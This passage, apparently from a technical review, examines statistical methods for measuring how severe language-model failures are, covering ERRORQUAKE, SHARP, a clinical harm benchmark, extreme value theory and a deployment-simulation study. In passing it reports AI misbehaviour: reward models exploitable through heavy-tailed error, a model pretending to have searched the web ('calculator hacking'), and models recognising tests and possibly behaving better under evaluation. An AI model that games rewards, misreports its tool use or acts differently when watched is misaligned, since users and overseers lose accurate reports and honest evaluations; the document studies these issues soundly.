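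Most of the other pairs have the same problem. Of the 31 pairs with separate intervals on the judges' scores, 28 compare models with different cutoffs. Nineteen of those 28 include either DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemma-2-27B, the only two models with a cutoff of 0.5 in the full run.

The differences aren't all artifacts, though. When Wang gave every model the same cutoff, 22 matched pairs still had separate intervals at 1.5, 38 at 2.0 and 27 at 2.5. So some models with similar error rates probably do differ in slope over these ranges. At a cutoff of 3.0, only two pairs remained, so the data provide little evidence about slopes among the most severe errors.

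The cutoffs also cast doubt on the claim that larger models have heavier tails. Among the 14 dense models, which use all their parameters for every word they produce, Wang found a rank correlation of −0.56 between size and b, where a lower b means a heavier tail. With a fixed cutoff, the correlation is positive, at +0.79 for a cutoff of 0.5 and +0.84 for 1.5. Wang attributes this to larger models' errors thinning out faster over most of the scale but more slowly near the top.

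The counts from the initial run don't support this explanation. Recalculating b from common cutoffs of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 gives correlations with model size of about +0.1, +0.7 and +0.3, so larger models don't appear to have heavier tails even near the top of the severity scale. The original negative correlation comes largely from Gemma-2-27B and Seed-OSS-36B, two of the largest dense models. They had the smallest b-values of the 14 models in that run, and both had a cutoff of 0.5.

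The ranking of models by b also changes substantially with the number of severity levels. When Wang merged the nine levels into seven, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.43 with the original, and with five levels it fell to 0.16. Merging levels naturally loses some precision, but a real difference in how models fail should still appear on a slightly coarser scale. A pilot study also found that human ratings reliably distinguished only six of the nine levels, so the ranking depends on distinctions that people have trouble making.

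### The human-consensus scores

The increase from 31 pairs to 85 depends on the human-consensus scores, whose origin is unclear. The paper reports 186,521 of these scores, about 360 times the 519 answers in the rating study. At one answer a minute, one person would need more than 3,000 hours to read that many. The appendix cited for the scores reports results from the model judges and describes no human raters. According to another appendix, a human-only check of the size result on five or more dense models is "not yet feasible".

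The preprint's public record mentions a "human-audit validation" but lists the paper as the only file. Even the main example seems to come from the judges' scores in the initial run, since its error rate and b-values match them. Unless Wang documents who rated the other answers, the 85 pairs shouldn't count as evidence from human ratings.

The count from the judges' scores is also unstable. It was 30 in the initial run, but it falls to 7 using only the first judge's score and rises to 58 using the lower of the two judges' scores.

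### Predicting severe errors from easy questions

A stable slope would let an analyst fit it to a model's errors on easy questions and predict how many severe errors the model will make on hard ones. Before testing this, Wang set a target of at least 0.75 for the rank correlation between the predicted and observed numbers of errors scoring 3 or higher. The actual correlation was 0.44.

The predictions did worse in absolute terms. Only 4 of the 21 were within a factor of 1.5 of the observed number, and the other 17 were all too low, which is more dangerous in a safety assessment than being too high. The slopes for easy and hard questions were about the same on average, but for individual models they typically differed by about 0.2 in either direction. An error of 0.2 in the slope b changes a forecast two points up the scale by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5. The paper therefore describes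 b as a summary of the distribution and advises against using it as a calibrated tool for extrapolation.

### Counting the severe errors

A simpler test avoids the problems with b because it compares tail mass, which requires no fitted curve and no assumption about the distance between levels. Wang counted each model's errors that scored 3 or higher and used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both models had the same underlying rate. After a correction for testing many pairs, 58 of the matched pairs differed significantly at this threshold, and 76 did at a threshold of 2.5.

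Models with similar error rates can differ greatly in how many severe errors they make. Gemma-3-4B and Llama 4 Maverick had error rates of 56% and 55% in the full run. But Gemma-3-4B made 371 errors that scored 3 or higher, at least 15 times as many as Llama 4 Maverick, which made at most 24.

The test still depends on the judges, and they raised many false alarms. In a pilot with 100 answers, they scored nine at 3 or higher, and the human rater agreed on only two. The human rater found no severe errors that the judges had missed, but two confirmed cases are too few to show that the judges rarely miss any. In a separate audit of 340 answers that judges had scored 2, a third deserved 0 or 0.5. Many of these were correct but heavily qualified, so a model with a cautious, wordy style might appear to make worse errors than it does. The share of answers scored too high ranged from 15 to 55% across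 models, but with only 20 audited answers per model, chance alone would produce about that much spread.

Small models may look worse because the second judge often failed to return a score for their answers. In the initial run, only 95 of Phi-3.5-mini's 4,000 answers received two scores. One judge's score is more likely to be extreme than the average of two, so the missing scores could inflate the count of severe errors for small models such as Gemma-3-4B.

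It probably can't explain the whole result. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B had the highest rates of severe errors in the initial run, but they appear in only about 23 of the 58 matched pairs. Larger models also differ from one another. Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Next-80B had similar error rates, 59% and 61%, but Ministral-14B made 231 errors scoring 2.5 or higher and Qwen3-Next-80B made 106. This twofold gap is more credible than the fifteenfold gap because missing judges are less likely to have caused it.

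### What a tail average adds to a mean

Unlike tail mass, TVaR (the average severity in the worst given share of cases) reflects how bad the severe failures are. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used it to compare 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, many of them designed to elicit bias. Three model judges assessed each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The researchers turned the assessments into four ratings between 0 and 1, which they combined into a risk score:

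L = −ln(1 − h₁) − ln(1 − h₂) − ln(1 − h₃) − ln(1 − h₄)

Each h is one of the four ratings, and a tiny constant keeps the logarithms finite. The formula stretches the top of the scale, so raising a rating from 0.98 to 0.99 adds as much to L as raising it from 0 to 0.5. Abhishek and colleagues caution that only the order of the scores is meaningful, and that they aren't probabilities of real harm. But the mean and TVaR both depend on the spacing between scores, which the formula sets.

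The table lists the models by mean risk. TVaR covers the worst 5% of prompts (about 45), and the last column gives those prompts' approximate share of the model's total risk score.

| Model | Mean | TVaR, worst 5% | Share of total from worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 | 35% |
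| Qwen3 235B | 0.59 | 3.90 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.21 | 5.29 | 22% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 | 22% |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 7.93 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 19% |

Abhishek and colleagues' results don't support their claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. They contrast Claude Sonnet 4.5 with DeepSeek Chat and Mistral Large, but the average risk of those two models is about eight times as high as Claude's, while their TVaR is more than three times as high. Ranking the models by TVaR instead of average risk swaps only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

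The paper also presents GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek Chat as a case where the tail would change a decision. But these models rank seventh and eighth on both measures, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their TVaR includes zero (−0.23 to 1.25).

The choice of judges affected the ranking more than the choice between the mean and TVaR. Leaving out either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge changed the order of three pairs of models. Both judges were also among the models tested. Refusals also complicate the comparison, because a model can get a low risk score by declining to answer.

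TVaR is more informative here when read with the mean. The worst 5% of prompts account for more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total risk score but less than a fifth of Llama 3.1 405B's. A developer could remove much of Claude's measured risk by fixing its answers to a few dozen prompts, while Llama's problems are spread much more widely.

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed comparing models by TVaR at every level, from the worst few percent of outputs to all of them. If one model does at least as well as another at every level, it has second-order stochastic dominance, and anyone averse to risk should prefer it. TVaR over all outputs is the mean, so the dominant model's mean is also at least as good. Comparing means and standard deviations doesn't guarantee that risk-averse people should prefer the higher-ranked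 model, partly because the standard deviation also penalizes unusually good outputs.

First-order dominance is stricter, requiring one model to do at least as well as the other at every quantile. Real models often satisfy neither condition, because each is better over part of the range. Nitsure and colleagues therefore measure how badly a pair violates dominance. They plot a curve for each model, square the gap between the curves, and calculate the fraction of the total squared gap that lies where the supposedly better model is worse. A result of 0 means complete dominance, and 1 means the other model dominates. They rank each model by its average result against all the others.

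In a test of 12 models on 5,000 instructions, Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure that counts wins over other models and ignores their margin. It ranked near last by second-order dominance, which uses tail averages, and also by first-order dominance, which doesn't. The win rate hid Flan-T5's poor outputs, but tail averages weren't needed to reveal them. In a second test, on the toxicity of about 200,000 text completions from each of five models, the two kinds of dominance produced the same overall ranking.

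These experiments are a good argument against win rates but only weak evidence that TVaR provides information that the other measures don't. The statistical tests also assume that scores have fixed upper and lower limits, so an insurer couldn't apply them directly to heavy-tailed losses.

### Severe harm in clinical advice

Medical researchers have a more direct reason to report severe failures separately. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) based the benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* on 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They have since added ten variants of each case, for a total of 1,100 tasks. In one case, a cancer patient has had a severe reaction to an infusion and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the next dose and referring the patient to an allergist, while Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested cautiously repeating the infusion.

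Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions for the harm that taking it would cause or, if the action was appropriate, the harm that omitting it would cause. An error counts as severe only if all three rated it severe, and otherwise it is put in a lower class. Lopez and colleagues resolved disagreements toward the higher severity, so the two studies' rates of severe harm aren't comparable, even though both use the World Health Organization's definitions.

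Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, which a count of false statements would not include. Some of these omissions may be less dangerous than they sound, because the automated grader often treated an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it.

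The benchmark reports an F1 score alongside the rate of severe harm. The score combines the share of a system's recommendations that were appropriate with the share of appropriate actions that it recommended. A mild error has a weight of 1, a moderate error 8 and a severe error 24. The researchers chose the lowest weights that kept the ranking of systems stable, so the weights aren't an estimate of how many mild harms equal a severe one.

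The F1 score already gives extra weight to severe errors, so it can't substitute for ordinary accuracy. Rates of severe harm differ more than eightfold between systems on the benchmark, but this doesn't show that they differ between systems with equal accuracy.

The number of tasks also overstates the amount of evidence. Answers to variants of one case tend to succeed or fail together, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.85. With 11 versions of each case, the 1,100 tasks provide about as much information as 115 to 185 independent ones. A severe-harm rate of 2.9% is based on the equivalent of three to five independent failures, so the benchmark can't rank the safest systems precisely. Wu and colleagues found no significant differences among the four clinical tools.

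Studying rarer failures would require much larger samples than physicians can easily rate. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes replacing physicians with a jury of language models, which would make larger samples practical. But the false alarms in ERRORQUAKE are a reason to check the jury's ratings against physicians' ratings, specifically on the answers the jury rates as most harmful.

### Tail mass, TVaR and tail shape

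A difference in one of these measures doesn't imply a difference in the others. Three models from ERRORQUAKE's initial run illustrate this:

| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 58.7% | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Answers scoring 3 or higher | 0.43% | 0.43% | 0.85% |
| TVaR, worst 1% of answers | 2.74 | 2.75 | 3.04 |
| b with the model's own cutoff | 0.66 | 1.12 | 0.94 |
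| b with a cutoff of 2.5 | 0.93 | 1.12 | 0.94 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B have nearly the same error rate, tail mass and TVaR, despite the large gap between their published b-values. Gemma-3-12B has almost the same b as DeepSeek-V3.2 when both fits start at 2.5, but it made twice as many errors scoring 3 or higher (34 against 17). A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 40, and it is weaker evidence because this pair was picked from many, so the comparison is an illustration, not a finding about the two models.

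The evidence is strongest for differences in tail mass. Models with similar error rates seem to produce different numbers of severe errors, although the size of the gaps depends on judges that overrate severity. TVaR also varies widely between models, but in SHARP, ranking models by TVaR gives almost the same order as ranking them by the mean. Differences in tail shape among the most severe errors remain unproven, since only two matched pairs had separate b-values from 3.0 upward.

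A developer choosing between two models can use a difference in tail mass, which is how much of the severity distribution lies above a cutoff. An insurer who wants to extrapolate to failures worse than any in the sample needs the shape of the tail, but ERRORQUAKE's scale ends one point above the cutoff.

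## Testing whether the severity tail is heavy

Predicting failures worse than any in a sample requires the second of the five premises, that the tail follows a regular curve. Extending a curve fitted to all the data is risky. *Forecasting extreme outcomes* (AidanGoth, 2023) gives the example of human height, which follows a normal distribution only within two or three standard deviations of the average. Extending the normal curve further underestimates how tall the tallest people are. Extreme value theory instead uses only the largest observations and describes how slowly the tail thins out with one number, the tail shape ξ (xi).

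### Peaks over threshold

The usual way to estimate ξ is the peaks-over-threshold method, which has four steps:

1. Choose a severity threshold u. The failures above it are the exceedances.
2. Subtract u from the severity of each exceedance to get its excess.
3. Fit the generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses, usually by maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed data most probable.
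4. Read off ξ. To estimate the probability of a failure far above u, multiply the tail mass above u by the probability that the fitted curve gives for an excess of that size.

The generalized Pareto distribution has two parameters, ξ and a scale σ:

P(X − u > y, given that X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

When ξ is 0, the right-hand side becomes e^(−y/σ), the tail of an exponential distribution. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and far out behaves like a Pareto tail with exponent α = 1/ξ, so the variance is infinite if ξ ≥ 0.5 and the mean is infinite if ξ ≥ 1. When ξ is negative, the tail ends at u − σ/ξ.

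The table shows what share of exceedances lie more than 2σ, 5σ and 10σ above the threshold for four values of ξ:

| ξ | Beyond 2σ | Beyond 5σ | Beyond 10σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 11% | 0.1% | none |
| 0 | 14% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 32% | 15% | 8% |

The first three curves are hard to tell apart near the threshold, where most of the data lie. At 10σ, however, one allows no failures and another allows about 20 times as many as the exponential curve.

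A theorem from the 1970s justifies this choice of distribution. For a wide class of distributions, the excesses approach the generalized Pareto form as the threshold rises, much as averages of many observations approach a normal distribution. But the theorem doesn't establish how high the threshold has to be for the approximation to be good. Belzile and Davison (2026) point out in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* that normally distributed data have a limiting ξ of 0 but approach it so slowly that the fitted value is negative in practice.

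In large samples, and provided that ξ is above −0.5, the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate is approximately

Var(estimated ξ) = (1 + ξ)² / n

where n is the number of exceedances, not the number of queries or failures. With 100 exceedances and a true ξ of 0, the standard error is 0.1. Estimates of −0.1 and 0.1 would both be unremarkable, even though they give very different forecasts at 10σ. The estimate can also be badly biased in small samples.

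Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 ways of choosing the threshold and tried most of them on 3,311 summer rainfall totals recorded in Padua between 1878 and 2016. Methods that fit the generalized Pareto distribution gave ξ from 0.07 to 0.24. Another group of methods, based mostly on an older estimator by Hill, gave 0.20 to 0.51. No method did best across all their simulations. They conclude that there is usually no correct threshold, because the change from ordinary to extreme values is gradual.

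Within the first group, the forecasts varied less than ξ did. Estimates of the rainfall expected once in 100 years ranged only from 108 to 125 mm, compared with 48 to 348 mm in the second group. An analyst who needs the probability of a particular loss may therefore get a usable answer even when the data are insufficient to determine the shape of the tail, as long as the loss isn't far beyond the sample.

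### How the usual checks can mislead

Analysts check a threshold and a fit with several plots and tests. Each can suggest the wrong answer, and reading the plots takes judgment.

A **mean excess plot** shows the average excess over each threshold. If the generalized Pareto distribution fits, the points form a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), so the line rises for a heavy tail, is flat for an exponential one and falls for a bounded one. Points at the right-hand end can be noisy because each averages only a few observations. The plot can also mislead even with plenty of data. Ghosh and Resnick (2009), in *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots*, simulated 100,000 values from a lognormal distribution, whose ξ is 0, and got a nearly straight plot whose slope implied a ξ between 0.21 and 0.25.

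The plot also fails for the heaviest tails, which have no finite mean excess to estimate. Ghosh and Resnick simulated 50,000 values with a ξ of 2 and got an estimate of 0.9999. More data would not have fixed this, because converting a positive slope to ξ always gives a number below 1.

The **Hill plot** shows an estimate of ξ for each k, and the analyst looks for a range of k over which the estimate is steady. The estimate is the average logarithm of the ratio of each of the k largest values to the (k+1)th largest. It is always positive, even when the tail is light and the true ξ is zero or below. Adding a constant to every observation also changes the estimate, which is a problem for severity scores with an arbitrary zero. In one of Ghosh and Resnick's simulations, with 100,000 values, the Hill estimate wasn't close to the true ξ at any k. Statisticians call such cases the "Hill Horror Plot",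 according to *Automated, Efficient, and Practical Extreme Value Analysis with Environmental Applications* (2016).

A **quantile plot** compares the observed excesses with those the fitted distribution predicts, and a good fit gives a straight line. The top few points matter most for extrapolation but vary the most by chance. For the Padua data, one automatic method selected the lowest candidate threshold, and every point fell within the expected band. But the band was so wide at the top that data with very different tails could also have fallen within it.

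**Goodness-of-fit tests** such as the Anderson–Darling test replace the visual comparison with a p-value. A low p-value is evidence against the generalized Pareto distribution, but a high one may only mean that the sample is too small to reveal a misfit. The standard versions also assume unrounded data, so they don't suit scores that come in steps of half a point.

A **threshold-stability plot** shows the estimate of ξ at a range of thresholds. Above a suitable threshold, the estimate should stay constant apart from chance variation. But neighboring estimates share most of their data, so they can move together and look more stable than they are. At high thresholds, the confidence intervals become so wide that almost any pattern is compatible with a constant ξ. Stable estimates also don't show that the curve fits the data, so an analyst needs to check the fit as well.

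### Tails of reward-model error

Researchers had used some of these plots on language models before anyone applied them to the severity of failures. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied reward models, which learn from human ratings to score a language model's answers. Developers train the language model to earn high scores but usually penalize it for moving too far from the original model. The penalty is meant to limit the damage when the reward model overrates bad answers.

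Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. Suppose training raises the probability of answers with a reward of about t from a tiny value q to c/t. The average reward rises by about c, and the penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) is approximately

(c/t) × ln((c/t)/q)

With a Pareto tail, q is roughly t^(−α), so the logarithm grows much more slowly than t and the penalty shrinks toward zero as t increases. With an exponential tail, q is roughly e^(−t), so the logarithm grows in proportion to t and the penalty approaches c. A heavy tail therefore lets the language model reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty, and if the extreme rewards come from errors, its answers may be no better than before.

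To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, the researchers used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked approximately normal and the Hill plot never stabilized, which is consistent with a light tail. For 30,000 sequences of random tokens, one outlier made the result ambiguous.

This evidence for light tails is indirect. The researchers measured the whole reward, not the error in it, though they argue that a light-tailed reward makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely. They relied on plots and didn't fit a generalized Pareto distribution. They also searched for text with unusually high rewards, but the gains they found were too small to exploit in the way the proof describes.

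### A test on four language models

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, fitted the distribution and set rules for what would count as a positive result. Zhou asked whether two models could have nearly the same average severity and the same TVaR but different values of ξ. If so, ξ would provide information the simpler measures miss.

Zhou gave four open-weight models 30,000 prompts each from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead a model to write something offensive. Each model wrote one continuation per prompt, and a classifier called Detoxify scored its toxicity between 0 and 1. The tail here is the worst few percent of all continuations, and most continuations aren't failures.

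A pair of models had to pass five checks:

1. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in their average scores lies within ±0.10.
2. The interval for the difference in TVaR over the worst 10% of continuations lies within ±0.20.
3. Each model has at least 500 exceedances.
4. Each fit passes the Anderson–Darling test, with a p-value above 0.05.
5. Each estimate of ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves two percentage points up or down.

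The first two limits apply to scores on the logit scale, explained below, where a change of 0.10 is about a 10% change in a small toxicity probability. The checks require evidence that the models are similar, not just a failure to find a difference, because a small sample can easily miss one. For a pair that passes all five checks, the two values of ξ must differ by more than 0.10 and their confidence intervals must not overlap.

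No pair met all these conditions. Zhou also describes three results that looked positive and then failed a check.

#### A difference that disappeared with more data

In a pilot, Zhou added random noise to Qwen2.5-3B's input embeddings to see whether this changed the tail. With 2,000 prompts per condition, ξ rose from 0.69 without noise to 0.97 with a moderate amount, and all the fits passed the Anderson–Darling test. When Zhou repeated the comparison with 30,000 prompts, ξ was 0.907 without noise and 0.916 with it.

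The pilot had only 100 exceedances per condition. The variance formula gives a standard error of about 0.26 for the difference, so a gap of 0.28 could easily have arisen by chance. The two confidence intervals also overlapped widely. Reporting them would have shown that the result was weak, which was not apparent from the estimates and the goodness-of-fit test alone.

#### A poor fit to scores that stop at 1

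The raw toxicity scores seemed to have very heavy tails, but the generalized Pareto distribution fit poorly for three of the four models. Zhou then converted each score s to its logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. On that scale, all four fits passed, and ξ was near or slightly below zero.

| Model | ξ, raw scores, worst 5% | p-value of fit | ξ, logits, worst 1% | p-value of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
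| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 0.080 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | 0.020 | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 0.004 | −0.10 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.21 | 0.002 | −0.18 | 0.25 |

Zhou attributes the heavy-tailed readings to the upper limit of 1. Mistral-Nemo's scores pile up near that limit, since 14% of the scores in its worst 1% are above 0.9. Fitting the raw scores in that range gave a ξ of −1.01.

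#### A result at one threshold

Zhou compared all six pairs of models on the logit scale at five thresholds, from the 95% to the 99% quantile. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B seemed to differ at the 97% quantile, where the gap in ξ was 0.139 and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. No pair seemed to differ at any other threshold. Zhou rejected the result because it failed the stability check, and described it as an example of searching through thresholds until one works.

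"Unconfirmed" would be a better description than "false". With about 900 exceedances per model, a gap of 0.139 is about three standard errors. That would be strong evidence in a single planned comparison, but it is much weaker when it is the strongest result from 30 comparisons. However, the same two models also differed by 0.095 in the same direction at the 99% quantile.

The published numbers also don't fully match the stated reason for rejecting the pair. Zhou writes that Qwen's estimates at the 95% and 99% quantiles both differ from the one at 97% by more than 0.05. But the reported values at 97% and 99% are 0.008 and −0.004, a difference of 0.012, so only the estimate at 95% can have failed the check.

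### Did the logit reveal the tail or change it?

Taking logarithms turns any Pareto tail into a light one, and a logit is nearly a logarithm when the score is small. The light tails on the logit scale, which Zhou calls the true ones, may therefore result from the transformation.

Taking logarithms reverses the earlier conversion from scores to losses, which turned an exponential tail into a Pareto one. If severity X has a Pareto tail with shape ξ above u, then

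P(ln X − ln u > y, given that X > u) = e^(−y/ξ)

This is an exponential tail, so its shape is 0 whatever the original ξ was. The original ξ becomes the scale σ of the new distribution.

The logit of a score s equals ln s − ln(1 − s), which is close to ln s when s is small. At s = 0.01, the logit is −4.60 and ln s is −4.61. Most of Qwen's scores were in this range. In the pilot without noise, its worst 10% of continuations averaged 0.0206. Half of those were above the 95% quantile, so that quantile was at most about 0.04. If the scores above it did follow a Pareto curve with ξ near 0.9, converting them to logits would have brought ξ close to 0 even without a pile-up at 1.

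The upper limit still matters for higher scores. At s = 0.9, the logarithm is −0.11 and cannot rise above 0, while the logit is 2.20 and has no upper limit. The logit therefore flattens a Pareto-like spread among small scores and removes the upper limit for large ones.

The reported fits don't separate these effects. Zhou's tables give the raw scores at the 95% quantile and the logits at the 99% quantile, so the scale and the threshold change together. Qwen's raw fit, with a ξ of 0.907, also narrowly passed the Anderson–Darling test. Zhou argues mathematically that a pile-up at the limit pushes ξ toward −1, which explains Mistral-Nemo's raw result at the 99% quantile but not the ξ values between 0.9 and 1.2 at the 95% quantile. An analyst could learn more by fitting the raw scores, their logarithms and their logits at the same thresholds.

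The same problem occurs in other fields. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, analyzed wave heights in the North Sea and estimated a ξ of −0.12, which implies a maximum possible height. They then analyzed the squares of the same heights, which are proportional to the drag force on an offshore platform, and estimated a ξ of 0.11, which implies no maximum. The estimated 100-year wave was 14.7 meters high in the first analysis and 16.3 meters in the second.

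So neither the raw scores nor the logits give the single correct tail. A score that can't exceed 1 can't strictly have a heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues call a bounded distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it over its range. Qwen's raw scores might meet that standard.

Whether either scale tracks harm matters more, and there is little reason to think that either does. Detoxify estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, so a score of 0.99 rather than 0.9 mainly indicates more confidence, not more harm. Zhou quotes three Mistral-Nemo continuations that scored within 0.003 of one another: a violent threat in a piece of fiction, a complaint about a soccer club and a report of other people's insults. If harm grew exponentially with the logit, a light tail in logits would mean a heavy tail in harm.

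The change of scale can also hide a difference in ξ. Two models whose raw scores had Pareto tails with ξ of 0.5 and 1 would both have a ξ of about 0 in logits, as long as most scores were small. They would differ in σ instead, which would usually change TVaR too, so Zhou's second check would exclude the pair before anyone compared the tails.

This probably made no difference for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, the one pair that Zhou found comparable. Their raw estimates were 0.907 and 0.934, with confidence intervals that mostly overlap. The data show no clear difference in tail shape on either scale, but they also don't show that toxicity has a light tail.

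### How much the comparison could detect

Only one pair, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, passed both tests of similarity. The other five pairs either differed too much in TVaR, and in some cases also in average score, or had confidence intervals too wide to rule out such a difference. No pair passed when Zhou halved the permitted differences, and three passed when Zhou doubled them. None of those three differed in ξ by more than 0.10.

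Zhou tested the final two criteria on simulated data with known values of ξ. With around 1,500 exceedances per model, the criteria detected a true difference of 0.15 about 90% of the time, but a difference of 0.10, the smallest Zhou was looking for, only about 46% of the time. The lower rate is partly by design, since about half of the estimates will fall below 0.10 when the true difference is exactly 0.10. When there was no difference, the criteria gave false positives in at most 4% of trials.

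Those figures apply to the planned threshold, the 95% quantile. Zhou chose the 99% quantile for the main comparison after seeing the data, because all four models passed the goodness-of-fit test there. At that threshold, each model has at most 300 exceedances, fewer than the 500 that the third check requires. Half of the stability check is also impossible, because no quantile lies two points above 99%.

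With 300 exceedances and ξ near 0, the estimates must differ by about 0.2 before their confidence intervals stop overlapping. A true difference of 0.10 would produce a gap that large less than 10% of the time. The observed difference of 0.095 is therefore compatible with no true difference and with one larger than Zhou was looking for.

Zhou also scored each continuation by its improbability under another language model, a score with no upper limit. This didn't show whether the tail was heavy either, because the generalized Pareto distribution failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model at every threshold tested. Many of the highest scores belonged to website code, boilerplate and leftover formatting, which are different kinds of text rather than more extreme versions of one kind. The distribution could also fit the severity of harmful failures poorly if the worst ones have several unrelated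 causes.

### How many queries a test would need

The variance formula also gives the sample size for comparing two models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of Δ in ξ with a standard test at the 5% level, each model needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

exceedances. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance. With ξ near 0 and Δ = 0.10, n is about 1,570. If the tail is the worst 5% of all outputs, as in Zhou's original plan, that takes about 31,400 prompts per model.

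Severe failures are usually rarer than this. Suppose that one query in 1,000 fails and that the tail is the worst 5% of failures. Only one query in 20,000 then produces an exceedance, so 1,570 of them take about 31 million queries per model. The table also shows the requirement for a heavier tail, with ξ near 0.9:

| Difference in ξ | Exceedances, ξ near 0 | Queries, ξ near 0 | Exceedances, ξ near 0.9 | Queries, ξ near 0.9 |
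|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 393 | 8 million | 1,420 | 28 million |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31 million | 5,670 | 113 million |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 126 million | 22,700 | 453 million |

These numbers are minimums. The formula assumes independent failures, so near-duplicate prompts would raise them, and Zhou's rule about confidence intervals is stricter than the standard test. By comparison, Wang reports that all but two of the ERRORQUAKE tail fits use between 41 and 965 errors per model.

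Generating the 31 million answers might take less work than finding the roughly 31,400 failures among them and scoring those failures accurately enough to identify the worst 5%. The translation and ERRORQUAKE results showed that judges can disagree substantially about which errors are most severe.

Testing whether a single model's tail is heavier than exponential takes less data. Detecting a ξ of 0.10 requires roughly 800 exceedances, or 16 million queries at the same failure rate. A developer could reduce the number of queries by lowering the threshold, but then the fit would depend more on ordinary failures. Using prompts chosen to provoke failures would also reduce the number, but the resulting ξ would describe the tail for those prompts, which could differ from the tail in ordinary use.

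## Estimating the probability of outputs too rare to sample

Suppose a developer tries 10,000 prompts and the model doesn't fail on any of them. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n independent trials produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.0003, so the test can't rule out 300,000 failures in a billion queries.

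Measuring a small failure rate takes far more trials than bounding it. If the true rate is p, the rate observed over n trials has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which for small p is about 1/√(np) as a fraction of p. Since np is the expected number of failures, getting the standard error down to 10% of the rate takes about 100 failures. That requires a million trials at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and ten million at 1 in 100,000. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) gives the same ten million figure for a model that is 99.999% accurate.

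### Replaying real conversations

Both calculations assume that the trials are a random sample of what users will ask. Safety tests seldom are, because testers mostly pick prompts that are likely to cause trouble. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to solve this problem at OpenAI by replaying real traffic. They took users' conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. A GPT-5 grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content or lying about the use of tools. They used the share of replies with each kind to forecast its rate after release. They analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

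Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of prompts that had provoked misbehavior in the past. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. It was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering could reduce.

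Replayed conversations also look real to the model. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similarly low share of replayed ones. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, any bound from a conventional evaluation would be too optimistic.

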